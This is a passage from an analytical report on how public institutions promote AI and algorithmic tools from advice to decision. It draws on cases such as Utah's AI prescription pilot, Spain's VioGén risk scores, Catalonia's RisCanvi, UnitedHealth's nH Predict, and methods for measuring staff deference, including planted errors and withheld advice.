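The third takes the most work and is probably the most useful, because only it can reveal a fact the AI never collected. In the rent office, the reviewer would read the applicant's file before looking at the summary. The reviewer wouldn't need to do this for every case. A small office could swap 20 files a month with a neighbouring city, so that neither city's staff judged their own system.

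The institution can also add a few wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue as a test. If the reviewers approve most of them, a 97% agreement rate is very little evidence that the system is right. Someone has to remove the planted cases before they reach a pharmacy or a claimant.

A doctor's name on a document doesn't show that the doctor reviewed anything. Every renewal in the Utah pilot carries the name of a licensed physician. But under the contract, the licensing division will not discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, if they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this limit on discipline.

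### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, had no say in the pilot's original approval. Its head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members learned of the pilot from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members then signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot (Cabrera, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, 2026). ABC News dates the letter to March, but the state's reply dates it to 20 April.

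The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision in its own right, in which a doctor reassesses the patient, watches for side effects and may adjust the dose. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued much the same and objected to any renewal without a physician's review at the time.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor reviews every renewal in phase 1, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. It also notes that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and objects that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The point about phase 1 is fair, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which was about the renewals in phase 2 that no doctor will have checked. The state promised that the system would have to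 show "consistent safety" before that phase begins. Its reply describes a procedure for scoring the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a doctor, but gives no figure that the system would have to reach.

The board still influenced the pilot. The state set up a joint working group with it, and on 6 May the office proposed new limits in *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctronic would have to stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it would have to ask about signs of bleeding before each refill, send the patient to a doctor at around day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, have since come off the list.

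The memo also considers whether the system should need the patient's medical record. It acknowledges that a missing record matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers, but recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. A serious argument against a strict requirement is that it would shut out many people who have no regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah. Another argument is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. This is less convincing because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memo itself gives as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter.

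The memo also proposes removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The contract had preserved patients' right to sue, but a patient who read only the terms would have thought they had no such right.

### Utah's programme since October 2026

Utah announced new health care AI pilots and outside evaluators on 5 October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. According to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*), the pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

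The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's, because the AI diagnoses the patient and starts a treatment. Its rules for moving between stages are also clearer. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are rules that block certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, the automated pathway pauses and physicians go back to reviewing everything. By contrast, the Doctronic contract specifies no injury or error rate that would automatically pause the pilot. The agreement becomes void if the company breaks its obligations and can't offer a remedy plan that the office considers adequate. The state can also end the pilot at any time and for any reason.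 An official who has spent a year defending a pilot may find it hard to use powers that depend so much on their own judgment.

Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the state's FAQ says any continuation requires a new decision. An expiry date is a good safeguard because it forces someone to review the evidence even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation for 2027 that the office published on 24 November and calls "not set in stone". Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed professional evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's phase 2 reviews would not qualify, because they happen afterwards.

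### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years building a welfare AI system and then refused to promote it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, June 2025) describes the project. The article was part of a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check was meant to screen welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation for errors or fraud. The city took unusual care in designing it, choosing a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. When tests on past cases showed that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, the developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank.

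The city then ran Smart Check on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also did not deliver the improvement over caseworkers that was supposed to justify it. The city ended the pilot that November. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, had opposed the project before the pilot began.

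Reweighting the data again might have made Amsterdam's next version fairer, but the city would have needed another live pilot to find out, because the first correction had also looked successful on past cases. That pilot would have exposed more applicants to mistaken investigations. Past investigations are also a poor basis for such a model because of selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the applicants who were investigated.

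Amsterdam could refuse Smart Check because it had measured errors separately by group and had treated the pilot as a test the system could fail. The Doctronic contract's benchmarks include no results by group, though the state plans to look at effects on groups of patients later. A system like Smart Check could reach 250 cases with a good overall agreement rate and still wrongly flag far more women than men. Refusing the system didn't make Amsterdam's existing process fair. Caseworkers went on deciding whom to investigate, so the city needs to measure their errors by group too.

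### A promotion record

The record below should fit on one page, with the test reports attached. The right-hand column shows how the rent office might fill it in. The figures are illustrative, and an office where errors are more dangerous would need stricter ones.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Summary and eviction risk score, version 3.1, with the supplier's model and the office's prompt |
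| Old role and new role | Wrote letters. Caseworkers may now weigh the summary and score when they decide |
| What it may not do | Grant, refuse or rank applications, send messages, or change records |
| Cases left out | Court hearing within seven days, disputed tenancy, irregular earnings |
| Evidence so far | Results of the silent trial and the caseworker trial, each beside the pass mark set in advance, and what neither trial tested |
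| Approver | Head of housing support, by name. The supplier and the project manager may not approve |
| Objections | The tenants' association's letter and the office's reply, both in full |
| Reviewers | Two caseworkers from a neighbouring city, who read the file before the AI output |
| Stage 1 | 250 applications, two caseworkers, all checked before the decision. Move up if no summary contains a serious error |
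| Stage 2 | Next 1,000 applications, half checked before the decision. Move up if there is at most one serious error and every named group meets its own pass mark |
| Stage 3 | All eligible applications, 20 checked each week, with monitoring of how much staff rely on the system |
| Serious error | A missing hearing date, or any mistake that would change the outcome |
| Stop at once if | A serious error reaches an applicant, or reviewers find two in a month. Caseworkers go back to reading the file without the AI |
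| Return to stage 1 if | The model, prompt, score threshold or type of case changes |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval, unless the approver signs a new record |
| Decision | Approve, refuse or repeat the stage, with the reason, date and signature. The office publishes refusals too |

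## How advice became the decision without anyone deciding it

A promotion record is useful only if somebody notices that a system is being promoted. In the five cases below, nobody presented the change as a promotion. Each institution could name a person who formally made the decision, such as a police officer or a judge, but a score or an AI-written text influenced the result more than anyone had openly approved.

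### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police decide which women needed protection most urgently. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether he used a weapon. A formula gives some answers more weight than others and calculates a risk level. A woman at high risk may get regular patrols near her home, while one at low risk gets mainly follow-up calls.

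The ministry described the level as a recommendation that officers could raise if they saw a danger the form had missed. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave the New York Times much the same figure for a 2024 investigation, which The Star republished.

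The ministry approved a protocol that attached protective measures to each level, which gave the score much of its influence. Nobody seems to have decided that officers should stop questioning the levels. But whatever the ministry calls them, the levels are defaults, because they take effect unless an officer changes them.

Judges see the score too. In 2016 a woman near Seville, Stefany González Escarraman, told police that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

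In 2018 a judge in Castellón refused to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk to their mother as low. The father killed both girls seven months later. The judge had used a score for the mother's risk to help decide a question about her daughters. In 2019 the ministry added a check for children at risk.

### What the killings show

The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them and found that 55 (56%) had a negligible or low score. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, and the ministry would not disclose their scores.

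VioGén gives most women a low score (83% of active cases in 2024), so many of the killings would be among them even if the formula ranked women well. If that share also held in earlier years, women with higher scores were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low scores. This comparison is rough and may understate how well the scores ranked women, because police gave more protection to those at higher risk.

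The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also notes that only about 0.03% of the women in the system have been killed, which makes killings very hard to predict. These are fair points about the formula, but they also give judges reason not to treat a low score as evidence that a woman is safe. By the ministry's figures, 14% of women with a low score reported being harmed again.

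### What VioGén 2 changed

Spain replaced the software with VioGén 2 in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). In mid-2025, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced new police rules. They abolish the negligible risk level, partly because some women who had received it later suffered serious attacks. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources, tell her her risk level and agree a personal safety plan with her. Telling her the level is a change, since only 35% of the women interviewed for Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* had known theirs.

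The software still assigns the level automatically, and officers may still only raise it. The measures for each level are compulsory, though officers can add others. The reform mainly improves the information that goes into the formula, although Sanz Gallardo describes it as widening human oversight. Making the measures compulsory protects women from an officer who would do less, but it also makes the score a default by rule, so its accuracy matters more.

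Some answers on the form cause the software to warn the judge and prosecutor that a case could become lethal and to recommend a further assessment through the court. That assessment would give the judge a second opinion, but only if someone is available to do it. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that Spain's units for assessing victims are overloaded or do not exist yet, although a senior prosecutor calls VioGén 2 a "good" tool.

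VioGén had 106,553 active cases at the end of November 2026, 22 of them at extreme risk (Europa Press, *VioGén registra 106.553 casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). In October, Madrid's regional government had asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). That share alone doesn't prove the risk levels are too low, since nobody knows what the right share is. After studying dozens of killings and attempted killings, the ministry is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors, which the next government will have to introduce (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

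Outsiders have had to press for information about how the system works. In November 2026, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the technical incidents recorded in both versions (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). The ministry does not appear to have published how often officers raise a level under the new rules.

### Risk levels in Catalan prisons

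Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings in RisCanvi, which returns a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 staff members, known as validators, then decide whether that level is right. Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, told AlgorithmWatch that the result guides decisions without dictating them, and that validators agreed with the program's level in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

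The program was not accurate enough to explain so much agreement. An official report in 2014 found that it rated 77% of inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. Because relatively few inmates reoffended, about four in five of its warnings were wrong.

Catalonia still uses RisCanvi, which had no external audit in its first eleven years. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) describes an audit from January 2024 which found that the full assessment missed 72% of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently. This is far worse than the 2014 result, but the two reports cover different offences and may count a medium risk level differently.

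An inmate who wants to challenge the level has little to appeal against. According to AlgorithmWatch, judges treat the decision as the prison administration's own, and the rules on automated decisions don't apply because the program's output isn't binding. The EU Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA about its credit scores.

### A prediction of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict in some of its private Medicare plans, which cover mainly people over 65. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, the program predicts how long they will need to stay there by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth says that the prediction is a guide for staff and families, and that doctors decide what to cover under Medicare's rules.

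The health news site STAT reported in November 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set targets for following the prediction. Case managers were to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Unless longer and shorter stays cancelled each other out, the target left case managers almost no room to disagree with the prediction, even though the program's official role had not changed.

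Families of two patients who had died sued the company that month. They allege that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the prediction, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed but more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. No court has found these allegations true. Even if the appeal figures are right, they don't give the program's error rate, because the few people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some claims but let the families pursue others, including the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contract by not leaving decisions to doctors and clinical staff. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

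The evidence on refusals is firmer. In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported, using company data, that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care requests had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review in those years, but the figures don't measure how much of the rise was due to nH Predict or how many refusals were wrong. In February 2024, Medicare's regulator told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, as long as they based each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

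### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Scholarly associations sued, and court records show how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had screened the grants. One employee gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The prompt required an answer that began with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters. It did not define DEI, and ChatGPT answered yes for a museum's plan to replace its heating and air-conditioning.

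A short description may be enough to sort grants into piles for people to read. In this case, ChatGPT's answers became part of the material DOGE staff used to choose which grants to cancel, and the agency sent termination letters in its acting chair's name. Nobody had announced a role for ChatGPT or tested whether it could do the job. The DOGE employees also kept their own lists of grants they objected to, so it is hard to tell how many grants lost funding because of ChatGPT's answers. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that the cancellations were unlawful.

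### Two court orders with invented material

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit included made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Lawyers for one of the parties spotted the errors in each ruling.

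The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them in October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, which the office did not allow. A clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their offices' usual review. Neals then put his ban on AI into writing, and Wingate began requiring a second clerk to check each draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

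These systems were still called drafting aids, and perhaps their users still thought of them that way. But a draft becomes a ruling as soon as the court files it, so only the review could stop the software's errors from affecting people. A rule that drafts must be checked was not enough for either office, because nothing prevented a clerk from filing an unchecked one.

| Case | What gave the output more influence | Who approved that | Who exposed it |
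|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Protection tied to the level, heavy caseloads, judges who cite the score | The ministry approved the measures, but apparently not the deference | Researchers, journalists and an outside audit |
| RisCanvi | Validators who nearly always agree | Nobody, as far as is known | Journalists, from an official's own account |
| nH Predict | Targets for staying close to the prediction | Managers, according to STAT | Journalists and a lawsuit |
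| Humanities grants | Yes-or-no answers used to choose grants | DOGE staff | A lawsuit |
| Court orders | Drafts filed before review | Nobody | Lawyers in the two cases |

In each case, outsiders uncovered much of the output's influence on decisions. The court errors were discovered within weeks because the rulings were public and the losing side had lawyers with a reason to check every quotation. A woman who receives a low VioGén score, or a patient whose cover ends on day 17, is much less likely to find the mistake.

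### Why staff stop disagreeing

Disagreeing with the output often takes more work than accepting it. Martínez Cristóbal, relying on Eticas' work, writes that VioGén requires officers to write an extra report when they depart from the score. A police commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there each day. If each report took half an hour, raising the risk level in a quarter of those cases would add two and a half hours of work a day. An institution that wants reasons could instead ask for them in a random sample of cases, whether or not the officer agreed with the score.

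Heavy caseloads can make disagreement impossible even without extra paperwork. In some parts of Spain, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Once an institution staffs on the assumption that the software will sort the cases, nobody has time to review each one independently, and a manager who wants to restore that review has to hire people. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload rises.

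Martínez Cristóbal argues that fear of blame has the same effect. An official who releases a prisoner against the program's advice will have to answer for any new crime, while one who follows the advice can point to the protocol. This is plausible for RisCanvi but fits VioGén less well, because police cannot lower a score and nobody is likely to blame an officer for protecting a woman too much. He also relies on documents and theory, and did not observe or interview officials. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, suspects that following the system offers little protection, because people credit the system when things go well and blame the human for failing to monitor it when they go badly. An institution could reduce the fear by promising in writing not to punish officials for departing from the advice when doing so was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

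As a score passes from one office to the next, people tend to treat it as an established fact. The officer who fills in the form knows which answers were guesses, but a judge sees a list of answers and a risk level. Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her near Madrid in 2022, had a low score and a restraining order. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer replied the police would do nothing because the score was low. A tool can also move to a new setting. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes a risk assessment that researchers in the Basque Country developed for police and that courts there have also used since 2010.

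### A tool that clinicians ignored

Advice does not inevitably become the decision. The Kenyan clinicians who had AI Consult largely ignored its red alerts in the first month, until managers began coaching them. A clinic that had classified the software by how clinicians used it that month would soon have been wrong. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, gradually returned to their old habits.

In Kenya, the managers' pressure was probably good for patients, since experts in the later trial judged most of the red alerts appropriate. UnitedHealth's targets created similar pressure to follow a prediction whose accuracy is disputed. An institution should treat such pressure as a promotion of the system in either case, because it increases the harm the system's errors can do.

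### What high agreement proves

The 95% figure is not enough by itself to show that officers are delegating their judgment to VioGén, as Eticas concludes. It comes from the 2014 study, which predates the current form. Eticas also had no access to the system's data, and Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, dismisses the audit for that reason in a BBC report republished by Alliance for Hope. But the ministry never accepted Eticas' offer of a free, confidential internal audit, so it is partly responsible for the lack of better evidence.

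People would also agree often with a tool that was nearly always right. If an officer and a program judge the same cases separately, are each right 97% of the time, and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree in about 94% of cases without either influencing the other. Agreement will also be fairly high if most cases fall into one category, even when neither judges well. Two people who each put a random 83% of cases in a low-risk pile would agree 72% of the time by chance.

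VioGén's rules make the figure even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it, so the disagreement goes unrecorded. An officer who thinks it is too low may be able to change a doubtful answer, since the current rules let officers fill in the form repeatedly before they send the final version to the court. The record would then show no override, although the officer had changed the result.

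VioGén's accuracy is still a poor explanation for how often officers agreed with it. A 2017 study by López-Ossorio's team put its AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, which is useful but leaves a well-informed officer plenty of room to disagree. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, and the number of cases rated high almost doubled. By that later standard, many of the risk levels officers had been accepting were too low.

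High agreement limits how much reviewers can improve accuracy, whatever their reasons for agreeing. If they accept the output in 95% of cases, they can correct it in at most 5%. The 2014 figures for RisCanvi imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended and that the program was right about 59% of the time, counting a medium or high level as a prediction of reoffending. Validators who matched it in 95% of cases could have been right in at most 64%. This calculation combines a later statement about agreement with data on an older version, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows that an institution can't rely on reviewers who almost never overrule a weak program to make up for its errors.

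To tell agreement from deference, an institution needs to know what staff would have decided without the output. Researchers in Dane County could estimate this because the judge saw the score in only half of the cases. If Spanish officers would have chosen the same level in 93% of cases without VioGén, the 95% agreement rate would be harmless. If they would have done so in only 70%, the score would be changing the level of protection for about a quarter of the women who report violence. Spain has not published how often officers would have chosen the same level on their own, and after nearly twenty years few of them can remember working without the score.

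## Measuring reliance and withdrawing the role

An office that has only just approved an AI system can tell more easily than Spain's police whether staff agree with the system or defer to it, because its staff remember how to work alone. The office needs to track how often the system is wrong, how often staff follow its mistakes, and how often they overturn its correct outputs.

### Planted errors

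Suppose the benefits office adds 60 wrong recommendations to its caseworkers' ordinary work over three months. Each one concerns a real claim, but the testers have altered the AI's output, for example by counting a payslip twice. The software holds each caseworker's decision until a supervisor who knows about the alteration has corrected it, so no claimant receives a wrong answer. The testers exclude urgent claims because this step delays the decision.

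Staff follow 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 82%. The measured rate matches the office's guess when it set its pass marks. If the AI is wrong in 6% of claims and staff still overturn 3% of its correct outputs, this interval means that between 6.3% and 7.7% of final decisions will be wrong, which is still below the 8% staff get wrong without AI.

The test doesn't measure how often staff reject good advice. A caseworker who distrusted every output would catch all the planted errors and might still make worse decisions than before. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so testers should copy mistakes the system has made. The interval is too narrow if a few caseworkers handled most of the altered claims, because the result would mostly reflect their habits.

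Too many planted errors would make staff unusually alert. In three months the office decides about 5,000 claims and the AI makes about 300 mistakes of its own, so 60 planted ones shouldn't be very noticeable. The office should tell staff that it runs such tests and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Otherwise caseworkers will warn each other about suspicious files.

### Why the override rate can miss a bad update

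The supplier then releases an update that raises the AI's error rate from 6% to 15%. If staff keep following 70% of its errors, about 13% of final decisions will be wrong, or 2,610 a year, compared with 1,600 without AI. Even if staff follow 58% of errors, the bottom of the interval, the rate would be 11.3%. To match the 8% rate without AI, they would have to catch nearly two thirds of the AI's errors, about twice the share they catch now.

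Most offices already measure the override rate, the share of cases in which staff decide against the AI. The table shows how it might change.

| | Before the update | After, same behaviour | After, more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outputs that are wrong | 6% | 15% | 15% |
| AI errors that staff follow | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| Correct outputs that staff overturn | 3% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Override rate | 4.6% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
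| Final decisions that are wrong | 7.0% | 13.1% | 14.5% |

If staff behave as before, the override rate rises to 7.1%, which a manager could easily misread as more careful checking. If the new version also writes more persuasively and staff trust it a little more, the override rate doesn't change, but wrong decisions double.

A sudden change in the override rate is still a good reason to investigate, and the rate is easy to collect. But the office needs random checks like the rent office's, at 50 claims a week, to find out whether the AI has got worse. If the first 100 claims checked include 15 AI errors, the interval for the error rate is 9% to 23%, which is entirely above the 7.5% at which the AI stops being useful to this office.

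### Time per case

Records of how long staff spend on each case can reveal decisions made too quickly to have been considered properly. A caseworker who decides a 30-page claim in 40 seconds hasn't read it. Recording whether she opened the file before the AI's output, after it, or not at all is even more informative.

Beyond such extremes, the time spent on a file is hard to interpret. The office probably approved the system partly to save time, so a fall from 40 minutes to 30 could mean less typing or less thought. A long time is also weak evidence of careful work, because a file can stay open over lunch. If managers set a minimum time, some staff will leave files open until it has passed.

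### Recording a judgment before the advice

An override rate doesn't distinguish a caseworker who already agreed with the AI from one who changed her mind after seeing its output. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) propose recording the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision, and marking each as right or wrong. They applied this method to four experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one.

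In one experiment, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in knee scans, and in another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases, and the orthopaedists' in 72%. But the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. The researchers' influence index measures how much agreement with the AI rises after people see its advice, allowing for chance. It was zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists.

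The AI's influence doubled the orthopaedists' odds of a correct diagnosis. The radiologists gained almost nothing, and they usually kept their own answer when it was wrong and the AI's was right. The X-ray experiment used only 12 images, so its figures are rough. In a third experiment, on heart traces, clinicians agreed with the AI in 79% of cases, but both were wrong in 27% of those cases.

The benefits office could ask for a first judgment on a random 10% of its claims, which is 2,000 a year. Before the update, the results might look like this.

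| First judgment | AI output | Final decision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 1,730 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 94 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 74 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Staff overrode the AI in 92 of these claims, the same 4.6% as before. The table also shows that the advice corrected 94 mistakes and introduced 74, which can't be worked out from the override rate. The net gain is only 20 correct decisions, so a small rise in bad advice would eliminate it.

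To establish the right answers, a second caseworker would need to recheck only the 260 claims on which the first judgment and the AI disagreed, though she would miss the 10 claims on which both were wrong. A more serious weakness is that people who know advice is coming may put less thought into their first answer, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

### Withholding the advice at random

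The office can also hide the AI's output in a random tenth of claims and compare the decisions on those claims with the rest. This shows whether the AI influences decisions, even if nobody knows which decisions are right. If staff refuse 14% of claims with the advice and 10% without it, the advice must be changing at least four decisions in 100. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

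Measuring whether decisions improve takes more data. With a tenth of claims withheld, the office couldn't reliably confirm its one-point gain within a year, but it would very probably detect the five-point loss after the update within three months if it could tell which decisions were wrong.

This comparison shows how well staff do without the advice now, which may be worse than before the system arrived. If so, the AI would seem to help even if decisions were no better than they were originally.

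### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether doctors who used such a tool became worse at finding adenomas without it.

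Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to allow for doctors getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

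| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that the AI had helped, although detection with AI was no higher than before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors in those trials' comparison groups had used AI before.

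The main objection is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

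Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. They look for growths during withdrawal and see less if they rush. Detection fell by 15 points among the five female doctors and by 3 points among the 14 men, so the five women account for about two thirds of the total decline. With so few doctors, this could easily be due to chance or a change at one centre. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, which is mildly reassuring because these are the most likely to become cancer.

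The study is therefore weak evidence that AI destroys skill, but better evidence that institutions shouldn't assume unaided performance will hold up. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill in medicine and calls this study an early signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, mentions a prospective trial in which doctors' unaided skill neither improved nor declined.

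A change of habit could be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill, but either would affect the measurements. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers became worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from AI. The first judgments the benefits office collects could be less accurate for the same reason.

### Why lost skill makes withdrawal harder

If the benefits office's staff still get 8% of claims wrong when they work alone, switching off the updated AI would cut the error rate from 13% to 8%. If their unaided error rate has risen to 12%, switching it off would cut the error rate by only one percentage point. If it has risen to 14%, the office would make more mistakes by switching off a system it knows is bad than by keeping it. Less skilled staff would probably also catch fewer of the AI's errors, so the error rate with the AI could rise too.

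A clinic faces a harder choice if its tool still works. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which an AI device raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. A clinic that withdrew such a device would lose that benefit, and its doctors might also find fewer adenomas on their own than they did before they used it. The clinic may not be able to choose when it loses the device, because a cyberattack could suddenly make the AI unavailable, as Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out.

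### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

After the bad update, a caseworker still decides every claim, so the office would keep complying with any rule that merely requires a human decision. Ben Green, who also co-wrote the experiment on simulated bail and loan decisions, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules often make matters worse.

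Green argues that people can't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, though the policies assume they can. This assumption makes flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt. The agency can then blame the employee who signed the decision, while the supplier says that its product only gives advice. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on one practical reason for poor oversight, that reviewers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases.

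Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

People do sometimes catch errors. Green himself discusses Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect were more likely to override a risk score when a software fault had made it wrong. They may have noticed because they had other information about the family. Green also accepts that some designs, such as making people think before they see the advice, can reduce over-reliance. But the trials with doctors and skin images found no clear gain in accuracy from having people judge first, so an office would have to test such a design on its own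 staff.

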